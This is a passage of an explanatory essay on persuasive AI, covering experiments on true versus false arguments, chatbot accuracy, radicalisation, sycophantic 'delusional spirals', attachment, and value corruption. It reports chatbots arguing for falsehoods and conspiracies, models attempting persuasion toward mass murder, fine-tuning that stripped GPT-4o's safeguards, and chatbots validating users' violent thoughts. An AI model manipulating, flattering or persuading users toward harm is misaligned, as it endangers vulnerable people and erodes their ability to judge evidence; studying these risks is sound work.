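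People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Claude raised this to 82.4% when it argued for the right answers and lowered it to 55.1% when it argued for the wrong ones. It therefore did more harm than good, by 15.1 points to 12.2. But there was also much more room for harm, since most people would have answered correctly anyway. Dividing each effect by the room available reverses the ranking:

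12.2 ÷ 29.8 ≈ 41% of the mistakes corrected

15.1 ÷ 70.2 ≈ 22% of the right answers spoiled

Neither measure shows conclusively whether true arguments have an advantage. Presumably, many of the people who would have answered correctly knew the answer, while many of the others were guessing, and a guess is easier to change. The second measure may therefore show only that knowledge protects people from false arguments. That protection gives true arguments some advantage, but the advantage disappears on subjects where people know nothing and could reverse where most people start out wrong.

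Human persuaders raised accuracy to 78.0% when arguing for correct answers and lowered it to 62.4% when arguing for incorrect ones, so Claude's lead over them was larger when it was misleading people. Jones and colleagues found a similar pattern in one of their experiments, where humans had a significant truth advantage and AI did not. This may be because people find it hard to lie. If so, the advantage won't carry over to a machine that argues either side equally well.

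Jones and colleagues also found that humans who had first answered a question wrongly were about as successful when they argued for the right answer (57%) as those who had known it (55%). This suggests that a true claim can have some advantage even when the person arguing for it doesn't believe it.

An AI's training can also give true arguments an advantage. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models were more persuasive when they defended positions they had favoured before the debate, yet judges who compared the arguments side by side tended to rate those that went against the models' views as better. If a model has mostly learned true things, its preferences will give true arguments an advantage. But a developer can change those preferences, so the advantage depends on the developer.

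### How accurate are persuasive chatbots?

In the *Levers* study, Hackenburg and colleagues had an AI with web search check 466,769 claims from the political conversations. They compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers, and the two agreed closely. Overall, 81% of the claims were more accurate than inaccurate, but the settings that made AI more persuasive generally made it less accurate:

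- The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was right in 62% of its claims when told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions.
- Selecting the most persuasive replies from openly available models reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.
- In the most persuasive combination of settings, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

The evidence suggests that these chatbots' errors are a by-product of making more claims, not what makes them persuasive. A model that has to produce 25 facts in a few minutes probably runs out of ones it can state accurately. When the researchers compared conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive. An expert commenting for Science Media Centre Spain points out that neither this study nor the election experiments claim that inaccurate information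 persuades better.

The researchers also told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to make things up, but this didn't make it significantly more persuasive. This was a weak test because the instruction raised the model's share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Training models to imitate successful conversations provided better evidence that persuasion and accuracy can be separated, since it made them 4.9 points more accurate without significantly changing how persuasive they were.

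In Lin and colleagues' election experiments, most claims were also accurate, but chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones. The pattern held across countries and models, even though the researchers told every chatbot to stick to facts. Vargiu and Nai attribute the difference to imbalances in the models' knowledge. A model may therefore produce more misleading claims for one side than the other, even if no one intends it.

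These errors matter more because listeners apparently had trouble spotting them. In the 2026 contest with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people whether their partner had "lied or made things up". The correlation between their answers and the share of inaccurate claims was 0.05, so the errors accounted for about 0.25% of the variation in suspicion. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly linked as accurate ones to persuasion and to people feeling they had learned a lot. Argument can be Alexander's asymmetric weapon only if people recognise better evidence when they see it, and in these conversations they apparently couldn't.

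### Telling the AI to be accurate

A chatbot may be able to filter out false claims even if listeners can't. In their third experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whereas before it had been allowed to invent evidence. The effect of promoting a conspiracy theory fell from 11.9 points to 4.6, while debunking worked about as well as before. In the simple model above, this lowers the share of conversations that must argue for the truth from 48% to 29%.

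The instruction worked in two ways. In about 15% of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote a theory, it did not, and often argued against the theory as it went through the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the model did promote the theory, it raised belief by about 7.6 points, 64% as much as without the instruction. Of the total reduction of 7.3 points, roughly 4.3 came from weaker arguments and 3.0 from the model's failure to take the assigned side. The experiment was not separately preregistered, but the difference is large.

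GPT-5.2 behaved like this without any such instruction. When Costello and colleagues told it to promote conspiracy theories and allowed it to lie, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused in 15.6%. Belief fell by 14.0 points on average. The other three frontier models in the same experiment usually complied, so developers can build this kind of resistance but don't always.

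An accurate chatbot can still mislead. Costello and colleagues' first two experiments allowed GPT-4o to invent evidence. Among conversations in which it promoted a theory, the quarter with the most accurate claims still raised belief by 10.7 and 11.5 points in the two experiments respectively. Some of these theories may have had more true facts to cite, but the result shows that the accuracy of individual claims is a poor guide to whether the conclusion is true. Ordinary training may add to the problem, since *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that models made more true but misleading statements after training on human ratings of their replies.

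The larger problem is that the operator has to want the chatbot to be accurate. A propagandist won't instruct it to be, and can use a model that follows orders. Accuracy instructions therefore protect better against careless operators than against dishonest ones.

### From one conversation to a whole society

In most of these experiments, each person heard one advocate and then answered a question. Outside the experiments, people have more chances to find out that an argument is wrong, because opponents reply and journalists check claims. People also remember who misled them. True arguments could therefore gain an advantage over time, even if they have none in a single conversation.

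A reply from the other side helps the truth only if it weakens a false case more than a true one. If two equally persuasive chatbots argue in opposite directions, their effects on people's views may cancel out. Speaking order can also matter more than truth. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* found that when two debaters took turns, the second had an advantage.

At the end of the conspiracy experiments, a second chatbot read the transcript and rebutted the first one's false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had been before the first conversation. The participant who had become 99% sure about the chemicals ended at 10%. In the fourth experiment, people who had heard the debunking also had a corrective conversation, and it left the effect of the debunking intact. False arguments had been about as persuasive as true ones, but only the true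 ones kept their effect after the corrective conversation.

Corrections help more when more of the misled people see them. Suppose that true and false arguments both move people by 12 points, and that a quarter of the misled people later receive a correction that returns them to their starting point. The average effect of the false arguments drops to 9 points. Beliefs then improve on average if more than 9 ÷ (12 + 9) ≈ 43% of conversations use true arguments, compared with 50% without corrections.

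The experimental correction had advantages that real ones usually lack. It came within minutes and responded to what the person had just read. The researchers had also already warned people that the first chatbot might have used false information. Outside an experiment, the dishonest side can publish its own "corrections", and the public has to decide which checker to believe, which is the disagreement about trust that a second bridge inspection couldn't settle.

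Reputation has a similar weakness, because it depends on people noticing that they were misled. People do seem to trust an AI less after it misleads them, at least on questions where they know enough to notice. In the quiz, Claude's influence fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question when it argued for wrong answers, but did not decline significantly when it argued for right ones. Liu and colleagues also found that people who had stayed at least 80% confident in the correct answer while Claude argued against it followed its advice 60.5% of the time afterwards, down from 72.6%. Human persuaders showed no such drop.

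But an AI can lose its reputation unfairly. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that a chatbot defending the consensus of academic economists, with instructions not to deceive, became less persuasive when people believed it was politically biased. A campaign that can't refute an honest chatbot may therefore be able to make it less persuasive by calling it partisan. Dishonest operators can also escape a bad reputation by starting again under a new name.

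The most encouraging evidence is about what people share with others. In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about their conspiracy theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they would be to share it. Debunking reduced the proportion who would publish a post supporting the theory by 23.9 percentage points and increased the proportion who would publish one against it by 22.2 points. When Claude and Grok promoted the theory, each increased supportive posts by only about 9 points, and neither increase was statistically significant. In conversations where the models followed their instructions, debunking changed what people would share about three times as much as promotion did.

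People may be more careful about what they say in public because spreading a falsehood can embarrass them. If so, many people who pick up a false belief from talking to an AI would not pass it on, while corrections would spread further. However, the posts were imaginary, and the participants had started out undecided. In a community where most people already believe the theory, people might be more embarrassed to post the correction.

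All these processes also take time. A false claim about a candidate that reaches voters two days before an election can decide the result, even if people refute it afterward.

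## Could AI arguments radicalise individuals?

Radicalisation is the process of coming to hold extreme beliefs, such as the belief that a political cause justifies killing civilians. Committing violence is a separate step, which most people with such beliefs never take. A chatbot could therefore spread extreme beliefs without causing an attack. It could also help cause an attack by encouraging someone who already wants to hurt somebody, even if it doesn't change that person's politics.

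Researchers can't ethically test whether AI turns people into supporters of terrorism. In the closest experiments, AI made undecided people find conspiracy theories more plausible, and researchers then corrected the false claims. Evidence on radicalisation must therefore come mainly from tests of what chatbots will argue for and from records of extremist groups and vulnerable users.

### What draws people into extremism

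Terrorism researchers describe radicalisation as a social process that varies a great deal from person to person. They don't think people become extremists mainly because they heard a convincing case, which makes a better arguer less dangerous than it would otherwise be. A grievance, such as a humiliation or the death of a relative, may leave someone looking for an explanation and somebody to blame. An ideology supplies both, but people often meet it through friends, relatives or an online community, and they may stay more for the company and status than for the doctrine. Online propaganda can contribute, but it is rarely enough by itself.

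Recent European evidence is consistent with this. World Border Congress' *When violence shapes identities in a larger pool of perpetrators* (2026) summarises a report by Europol, the EU's police agency, which found that a significant number of perpetrators use violence to gain identity, recognition and belonging. For them, the ideology may be little more than a justification for joining a group they already find attractive. The group no longer has to meet in person. According to ASIS International, the same report describes how people are radicalised and recruited on social media, encrypted messaging services and gaming platforms, without direct contact with an established organisation.

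A chatbot that only argued for extremist views would add to an already large supply of propaganda. It seems more dangerous for a chatbot to listen to someone's grievance every night and take his side, because it would then also provide some of the company that an extremist group offers. It still couldn't give him the respect of other members unless it introduced him to some.

### Will chatbots argue for violence?

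A terrorist group that wanted an automated recruiter would first need a model that complies. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) tested whether models comply with requests to persuade in *It's the Thought that Counts*, a study for FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. Their Attempt to Persuade Eval contains 600 statements in six categories, ranging from harmless facts to acts that almost everyone condemns, such as mass murder and human trafficking. They instructed each model to persuade a user of a statement. A second model played the user, who initially rated the statement between 0 and 20 out of 100. A third model judged whether each reply attempted to persuade the user, regardless of the attempt's quality.

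Every model argued for the harmless statements. On the 100 most harmful ones, the models differed widely in their first replies:

| Models | Attempts to persuade on the most harmful topics |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash | Frequent, across most kinds of harm |
| GPT-4o | 59 of 100 topics |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Opus | About 30% |
| o3, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 4 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 8B | Few or none |

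When the researchers asked GPT-4o to help directly with the same harmful acts, it refused every time. Its safeguards apparently covered requests for help with a crime much better than requests to talk someone else into committing one. The finding doesn't depend much on which model judged. With other judges and another simulated user, GPT-4o's rate ranged from 56% to 74%.

Developers can reduce these rates quickly. After Kowal and colleagues told Google about their results, the next release of Gemini 2.5 Pro had an attempt rate about 50 percentage points lower on two of the worst kinds of harm. In preliminary tests, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made almost no attempts. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

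However, better safeguards may not stop a determined recruiter. The researchers used a service that OpenAI offers to customers to give GPT-4o further training designed to remove its safeguards. The model had refused on 9% to 39% of harmful topics, depending on the kind of harm, and after this training it refused on 2% or less.

The test measures whether models comply, so nobody knows whether these appeals would have persuaded a real person. The models also attempted persuasion less often when the researchers extended conversations to ten turns, because they drifted off the subject or began to flatter the user. That would hinder a recruiter, who usually needs many conversations. The same researchers' *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (2025) argues in reply that even a low success rate could cause serious harm when the subject is violent crime. This is a good point, and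 it also weakens the objection that most people ignore unwanted messages. A reply rate of 1.7%, though poor for an election campaign, could be enough for a group that wants ten recruits.

### What extremist groups have done with AI

In a report attached to the *Letter dated 3 February 2026 from the President of the Security Council* (2026), the UN experts who monitor Al-Qaida and Islamic State wrote that terrorist groups had become more proficient with AI, mainly in propaganda meant to radicalise and recruit, but that this "did not represent a step change in capability". AI translation let the groups quickly reach audiences in several languages. The experts also noted that propaganda increasingly targeted young people through gaming platforms. Indonesia reported that extremists had recruited 110 minors this way in 2025, but the experts did not attribute those cases to AI.

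Other UN officials stressed the danger more. UN News (2026) quotes one who told the Security Council in February that terrorist groups increasingly use AI to radicalise and recruit people, and deliberately target children. In September, the secretariat of the Council's counter-terrorism committee listed AI, games and graphic violence among emerging trends in propaganda. It warned of an "acceleration gap" between the groups' tactics and governments' laws, according to Global Issues' *Terrorist propaganda is outpacing global efforts to stop it, UN report finds* (2026).

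These statements all describe growing use, but none gives the number of people AI helped to recruit. The monitoring experts rely on what governments tell them and acknowledge that reliable data are hard to get. Their report also covers only Al-Qaida, Islamic State and associated groups, so it leaves out far-right extremists.

Chatbot recruiters seem to have been rare so far. Blasiak (2025), in *Malicious Use of AI and the Race to Respond*, reported that extremists were looking into chatbots that could foster radicalisation, but that most of their newer uses of AI were still exploratory. Wells (2025), in *Mapping Terrorist AI Use*, found that terrorist groups had been relatively slow to adopt AI and mostly used it to improve things they already did. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* offers a partial explanation, noting that experiments with new tools expose a group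 to surveillance and that terrorists usually adopt technology after it has become widespread. Jihadist groups may also hesitate because their followers expect guidance from recognised religious authorities and might not accept it from a machine.

This looks more like a delay than a permanent limit, since chatbots are already very widely used. In *Countering terrorist propaganda in the age of AI*, Cosgrove, Livermore and colleagues (2026) expect AI to expose many more people to terrorist propaganda and perhaps to shorten the time between radicalisation and action, which has already shrunk over the past 25 years. The UN experts' findings neither confirm nor rule out this forecast.

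### When a chatbot agrees too much

A chatbot might also push someone towards extreme beliefs even if nobody intends it to. The usual explanation is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, which Barnes had predicted. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that chatbots' sycophancy and false statements contribute to delusions in people who are already vulnerable and use chatbots heavily.

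Suppose a man suspects his colleagues of plotting against him. He mentions it to a chatbot, which calls his suspicion understandable and suggests why they might be doing it. He takes this as a second opinion and returns more suspicious. The chatbot receives the earlier conversation along with his new message, so its next reply builds on what they have already agreed on. A friend would probably object at some point, or get tired of the subject. The same process could strengthen a grievance against a minister or an ethnic group.

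Even a careful reasoner could fall into this trap. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) presents the first formal model of how it might happen. A Bayesian is someone who updates beliefs according to the rules of probability. A much simpler invented example gives the idea. The man starts out 10% sure of the plot, which is odds of 1 to 9. He assumes that the chatbot is twice as likely to agree with him if he is right as if he is wrong, so each new agreement doubles the odds:

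odds after *n* agreements = (1 ÷ 9) × 2ⁿ

After the chatbot agrees five times, the odds are 32 to 9 and he is 78% sure. After ten times, he is 99% sure. His arithmetic is correct, but he wrongly assumes that the chatbot is more likely to agree with him when he is right. If it would have agreed either way, its agreement is no evidence, and he should still be 10% sure.

Real conversations contain a great deal of such agreement. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) studied 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 users who reported psychological harm or whose families reported it. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases. One user came to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide and that its employees therefore had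 to die, and later died by suicide.

That case comes close to radicalisation because it combines a grievance against an institution with a justification for killing. But the study had no comparison group. Sycophancy could be just as common in the logs of people who came to no harm, in which case it would not explain why these 19 people were harmed.

Newer models seem to do somewhat better. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), a reviewer described GPT-4o claiming to be conscious and asking the person to "stay with me". Reviewers found that GPT-5 calmed some conversations, but that it often seemed to validate a conspiracy belief just before correcting it.

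### How common are these cases?

The best medical estimate comes from a large hospital system in Tennessee. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 28 patients, or 0.013%, whose chatbot use had worsened a psychosis, a condition in which people lose touch with reality. The chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of them. It seemed to have set off symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three cases.

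The true number is probably higher, because the search could find only patients whose clinicians had mentioned AI in their notes. The figure isn't really comparable with OpenAI's, though Bergson and colleagues write that the two converge. OpenAI saw possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of its weekly users, whatever the cause, while the hospital counted patients whom a chatbot seemed to have made worse. Among a billion users, 0.07% would be 700,000 people, many of whom might have had the same symptoms without a chatbot.

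Other counts depend on people coming forward. The Human Line Project, a support organisation, had documented almost 300 cases by early 2026. Moore and colleagues mention seven lawsuits that two legal groups filed against OpenAI in November 2025, alleging addiction, delusions and suicide. A month later, 42 US state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers to demand safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs". The lawsuits and the letter present one side's account and don't establish that a chatbot caused the harm. None of the counts measures political extremism, so the number of people radicalised by agreeable chatbots is unknown.

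### Why case reports can't show the cause

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradicted medical advice. Drugs had brought on his manic episode. The chatbot may well have made the episode worse, but nobody can observe how he would have fared without it.

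Causation can also run the other way, since someone who is becoming psychotic may start spending whole nights talking to a chatbot. Delusions have long drawn on the technology of the time. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* traces this back more than a century, and a paper from 1919 described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" controlled them. Some people whose delusions now involve ChatGPT might in an earlier period have had the same illness, with delusions about a different machine.

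Coincidence alone would produce many cases of people developing psychosis while using chatbots. Suppose that 1 person in 5,000 develops a psychosis each year for reasons unrelated to AI. Among a billion chatbot users, that would be 200,000 people a year, and some of them will have discussed their delusions with a chatbot the day before they reached hospital. A few hundred documented cases are therefore consistent with chatbots having caused all of them or none. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of the psychiatric literature, likewise says that such reports can suggest how chatbots might do harm but can't establish that they do.

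Researchers could learn more by following and comparing similar people who use chatbots to different degrees, or by checking whether cases become rarer after a company makes its model less agreeable. Bergson and colleagues found that 24 of their 28 cases came after the release of GPT-4o, a notably sycophantic model. But far more people were using chatbots by then, and clinicians had probably become more likely to ask about them.

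### Four weeks with a friendly chatbot

Random assignment avoids these problems, and one large trial has used it to study emotional attachment. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which the researchers ran with the UK government's AI Security Institute. They adjusted the internal workings of a language model to make five versions, from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday, about either personal matters or politics. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation.

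The novelty of the warm versions wore off. Participants at first rated them 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but the lead had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth session. Attachment didn't fade in the same way. People with a warm version reported being about 6 points sadder when conversations ended. This sadness grew over the month, mostly in the last week, when they were about to lose access. They also felt about 10 points better understood, though less so over time. Moderately warm versions produced the strongest attachment, and the typical model released in 2025 was already somewhat warm by this measure. Four weeks of use had no discernible benefit for participants' psychological or social health.

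So a chatbot's manner can cause attachment within a month, which makes the companion that Barnes imagined in 2021 more plausible. An average of 6 points is still far from a partner's influence, and no chatbot in the trial tried to persuade anyone of an extreme belief. It is unclear whether attached users are easier to persuade. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (2025), a talk on the institute's research, Gausen emphasises that people differ in susceptibility and that researchers still understand the causes poorly.

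### Small averages and rare cases

Sceptics can point out that AI's average effects in ordinary life are small and that most of what persuasion achieves fades within months. If eight weeks of hidden arguments barely changed opinions on basic income, a chatbot is unlikely to turn an ordinary person into a terrorist. That seems right, but the average effect reveals very little about unusual people. Suppose that AI radicalises one user in a million and has no effect on anyone else. With a billion users, the result is

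1,000,000,000 × (1 ÷ 1,000,000) = 1,000 people

No existing experiment could detect AI arguments radicalising one person in a million. At that rate, the 76,977 participants in the *Levers* study would include an expected 0.08 such people. A study would need about 3 million participants to have a 95% chance of including even one. If that person moved from 0 to 100 on a scale of extremism, the average in a group of a million would rise by 0.0001 points. The fading of persuasive effects is less reassuring here too, because someone may act before the effect wears off, or go back to the same chatbot every day.

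Small average effects can also matter directly. If people's extremism followed a bell curve, and only those more than four standard deviations above the average were dangerous, about 32 people in every million would be dangerous. If AI moved everyone 0.034 standard deviations towards extremism, as much as the hidden arguments moved opinions on basic income, the number would rise to about 37. In a population of a billion, that would be nearly 5,000 more dangerous people. The calculation assumes that AI moves people near the extreme as much as everyone else, which nobody has measured.

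This reply relies on invented rates. The true rate could be a hundred times lower than one in a million, and by the same arithmetic almost anything that a billion people use will look dangerous. Experiments can neither detect nor rule out rates this small, so people who make this argument need other evidence, such as medical records or the companies' own chat logs.

The figure of a thousand also leaves out anyone AI might draw away from extremism. Conversations with AI have talked some people out of conspiracy theories. If chatbots led one user in a million into extremism and two in a million out of it, there would be a thousand fewer extremists overall. Most of the people AI did radicalise would never attack anyone. If one in a hundred did, the invented rate of one in a million would mean ten attackers among a billion users.

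## Could AI arguments derail moral progress?

Moral progress is improvement in how people treat others or in what they believe is right. The usual example is the end of slavery. HistPhil (2023), a website on the history of philanthropy, describes how British merchants ran a large and growing slave trade in the mid-18th century, but Britain abolished the trade in 1807 and slavery itself in 1833. Persuasive AI might reverse such improvements or prevent new ones.

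### Discovery or reflection

Moral realists think that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. On their account, the British discovered that slavery had always been wrong. Others think that moral progress means reaching views that people would endorse after careful reflection. They would count abolition as progress because a Briton of 1750 who knew how enslaved people lived, and thought about it honestly for long enough, would have rejected slavery too.

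When careful people reflect and reach different conclusions, a realist has to say that some of them are mistaken, whereas the reflection account can accept that all of them have improved. Sodoma, in *Functionalist Conceptions of Moral Progress and the Plurality of Ways of Life*, also argues that progress need not lead everyone to the same views, and points out that talk of progress has long been entangled with colonialism.

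Philosophers also disagree about whether progress has to come from moral thinking. *Moral progress* (Sauer, Blunden et al., 2021) gives the example of murder in Europe, which has declined since about 1450, probably because states got better at keeping the peace. This decline is moral progress on a broad conception, but not on a narrow one that requires people's moral abilities to improve. A chatbot that tricked everyone into opposing slavery would likewise produce progress only in the broad sense.

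On the reflection account, value corruption is a change in values that a person would reject after careful reflection. A moral realist can still use reflection as a test, since nobody can check the moral truth directly.

### Why a bad change is hard to notice

John Newton was an English slave trader who later became a clergyman. According to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, he was deeply religious but had no moral scruples about the trade. He looked back on it with horror only after abolitionists had begun to challenge it seriously.

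His horror at his old values is poor evidence that he had improved, because people judge their past views by their present ones. Someone whose values had got worse would probably also despise the old ones. *A Pluralistic, Dynamic Conception of Moral Progress* argues that research on bias and motivated reasoning should end any complacent belief that people today are "immune to the moral errors of previous generations".

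The historian Christopher Leslie Brown thinks that many people in the 18th century did see that slavery was wrong. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, he compares it to eating meat, which he thinks people know is cruel but do anyway because it is normal. If he is right, people can recognize some moral errors and still find them easy to live with, so a better argument may do little to correct them.

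### Values that fail in unfamiliar situations

Wei Dai, who imagined the machine that argues for any conclusion, described two ways that AI could corrupt human values and complained that AI safety researchers had neglected both. He started from a weakness of machine-learning systems. An image classifier may label nearly all ordinary photos correctly but fail in conditions that its training didn't cover, such as heavy snow. Someone can also make it fail on purpose with an adversarial example, an input chosen because the system gets it wrong. Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be more reliable. He suspects that they make sense only in a fairly small range of situations and give more or less random answers outside it.

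An AI that means well could therefore corrupt people's values by accident. It might give them so much power so quickly that their moral development can't keep up, or offer entertainment far more addictive than today's games and social media. If it tries many ideas to find what a person likes best, it may in effect be searching for inputs on which that person's judgment fails. It could also produce wrong but extremely persuasive moral arguments because the person asked for help.

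Corruption could also be deliberate. If different people own different AIs, each owner has a reason to change other people's values, even if the others lose more than the owner gains. Dai thinks attackers have the easier job, partly because success at persuasion is easy to measure, as Barnes also pointed out. Someone who is certain of one simple value, such as the glory of a god, can tell an AI to block every challenge to it and lose nothing, but someone who is unsure and wants to keep learning can't.

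A commenter objected that people can reason as well as react, and that reasoning has worked well in environments very unlike those in which humans evolved. Dai agreed that intuition and reasoning check each other, since people feel confused when the two disagree. But both can err in the same direction, as when people reason towards what they already want to believe. He suggested Nazism and cults as cases where human persuaders got past this safeguard. Values did go badly wrong in both cases, but cults also isolate their members and the Nazis also used force, so it's hard to say how much of the change was due to argument.

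Another commenter asked how people's values could be wrong if values are the standard by which people judge everything else. Dai replied that some of a person's values are less arbitrary than others, and that philosophy might show how to extend the less arbitrary ones to unfamiliar cases. This makes value corruption hard to define precisely, because people disagree about how to extend those values.

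### From equal votes to unequal ones

An invented example shows how a wrong moral argument might work. Anna believes that every adult should have one equal vote. She asks an AI assistant to help her think about fairness between generations, and it leads her through these steps:

1. A political decision matters because of what it does to people's lives.
2. People who will live with a decision for longer have more at stake in it.
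3. People with more at stake in a decision should have more say in it.
4. So the vote of a 20-year-old should count for more than the vote of an 80-year-old.
5. What matters is how long someone will probably live, so a healthy person's vote should count for more than a sick person's.

Anna would have rejected the last step at once if the assistant had started with it. The weak point is probably step 3. It works for small matters, such as letting the person who will sleep in a room choose its colour. But a vote also protects people from being ignored, and sick people need that protection more than most.

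Suppose Anna is 90% sure of each of the first three steps, and the steps are independent. She should be only about 73% sure that all three are true (0.9³). If she was 99% sure that sick people deserve an equal vote, the conclusion should make her doubt the steps instead of her old belief. In a conversation, she may never make that comparison, because she agrees to each step before she sees the next.

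AI could also search for arguments that work on her. If 1 in 100 flawed arguments would convince her, and the AI tries out 300 independent ones on an accurate model of her, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Real arguments overlap, and no one has shown that AI can model a person this well. But the calculation shows why Dai worries about searching for arguments. Anna may be right to trust an argument she comes across by chance but wrong to trust one that an AI picked from hundreds because it would convince her.

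Anna can't protect herself by rejecting every argument whose conclusion she dislikes, because good moral arguments often have the same form as her bad one. A slave owner might have agreed that suffering matters, and that Africans suffer as he does, long before he accepted that slavery was wrong.

### Arguments for staying the same

AI might also stall moral progress by helping people keep the values they have, like the man in Dai's example who wanted more faith in his cause. Brown explains that one traditional defence of slavery was that the enslaved were captives from a just war whose captors had spared their lives. By the later 18th century, critics treated this as a convenient fiction. A sugar planter in 1790 with access to a chatbot could have asked it for a better version of this defence, and then for a reply to every new abolitionist pamphlet, so that he always had an answer that satisfied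 him.

Persuading people to keep their current views takes less skill than changing their minds, because they want the argument to succeed. It is also harder to detect, since a study that compares opinions before and after a conversation would record no change. *Reflection mechanisms as an alignment target* warns that locking in current human values could be a moral catastrophe even if developers solve the technical problem of alignment.

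It's unclear how much AI adds to this danger, because defenders of slavery already had writers to argue their case. A chatbot might add to it by answering a person's specific doubt when it arises, before it has time to grow.

### The exchange between Dai and Christiano

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, agrees with Dai that value corruption is a real problem but thinks it is less urgent than alignment. In 2018 they compared estimates in the comments on Christiano's essay about what alignment means.

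Christiano gave a chance of more than 1 in 3 that AI would be clearly superhuman within 20 "subjective years", a measure that allows for fast AI packing more change into each calendar year. In those cases, he thought, alignment failures would destroy about 20% of the value of the future:

1/3 × 20% ÷ 20 years ≈ 0.3% of the future's value per year

He guessed that work on how society's values change would be about a tenth as cost-effective as work on alignment. Dai thought an existential catastrophe was about as likely to come from well-meaning AI corrupting human values as from badly motivated AI. He put each risk above 20% if superhuman AI arrived in that time.

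Dai then asked how Christiano could expect a loss of only 2% from value corruption. The 2% was Dai's own figure, apparently a tenth of the 20%. Christiano answered that his factor of ten compared what extra work would achieve, not how much was at stake. A problem can be enormous and still be a poor use of extra effort if nobody knows how to make progress on it.

Christiano's doubts were largely practical. He thought that once alignment was solved, people would already have a fair idea of how to protect their values, by separating moral reflection from competition and outside pressure. In the extreme version, someone reflects in isolation at their own pace and takes control of their resources when they are ready. He also suspected that most people don't care how their values change. Dai drew a more hopeful conclusion from this indifference. If users don't mind either way, the designers of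 AI systems can decide how well to protect them, and a few designers are easier to convince than the whole public.

They also disagreed about how to describe the problem. Christiano would normally say that society's values will change and that people have preferences about how they change. Dai compared this to saying that mathematicians have preferences about how their beliefs change, when their goal is to believe true things. If there are moral truths, a society could get the change it wanted and still be wrong. Christiano replied that wanting to end up with the truth is also a preference about how one's values change, so his description allows for moral truths.

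In practice, Dai and Christiano were closer than their estimates suggest. Dai counted about 20 full-time researchers working mostly on AI's motivation and none on value corruption, and argued that even a risk ten times smaller would justify two. Christiano was happy with a ratio of roughly ten to one. His tenfold gap is also much narrower than the hundredfold gap Rohin Shah calculated for AI persuasion.

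### What experiments show about moral judgments

Some experiments on AI persuasion, such as those on animal welfare petitions and universal basic income, touched on moral questions. Basic income is partly a question of what people owe one another. But a person can change their mind about it after learning what it would cost and still care about poor people as much as before. Opinion scales may also miss deeper changes. Linch counts any attempt to change someone's preferences, emotions or sense of identity as persuasion, even if no belief changes.

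*Let's not get ahead of ourselves* (2024), a philosophical review of research on moral reasoning without AI, concludes that "we have no idea if moral reasoning causes moral progress". In one experiment it discusses, participants judged different ways of saving five people that would kill one. Considering a method that involved direct physical contact first changed ratings of a less direct method by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Some philosophers think this happens because people notice that the cases are alike and try to be consistent, but there are other explanations.

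Half a point on that scale is about 8 points out of 100. AI has moved opinions on policy by more than that in a single conversation, though only about 2 points remained at the longest follow-up. Whether changes in moral judgment fade in the same way is unclear, because *Let’s not get ahead of ourselves* reports that no known study had tracked how long the effects of moral reasoning last. As with repeated AI persuasion, small changes could add up only if they happened often and persisted.

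The choice of dilemmas is another weakness. In one systematic review of reasoning and moral judgment, almost 80% of the studies asked about sacrificing some people to save others. Answers to those questions may be poor evidence of whether someone would come to accept a despised group as equals.

A test for value corruption would have to follow people for years, then give them time, facts and opposing arguments and check whether they still endorsed the change in their values. A large change in scores wouldn't be enough, because moral progress can produce one too. If John Newton had been surveyed about slavery in his youth and again in old age, his answers would have changed greatly.

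### What ended British slavery

If argument did little to cause past moral progress, persuasive AI is less of a threat to future progress, but also less of a help. The history of abolition gives some evidence that argument did little. Brown finds that many people disapproved of slavery well before they did anything about it. In the 1770s, American patriots blamed British slave merchants and the British blamed American planters, yet little changed. He argues that the American Revolution turned slavery into a political issue, and that opposing slavery then served other purposes people cared about. Quakers first gave up slaveholding partly to reinforce what it meant to be a Quaker. Thomas Clarkson, whom Brown considers the abolition movement's most important figure in England, joined in his early twenties and hoped to make his name.

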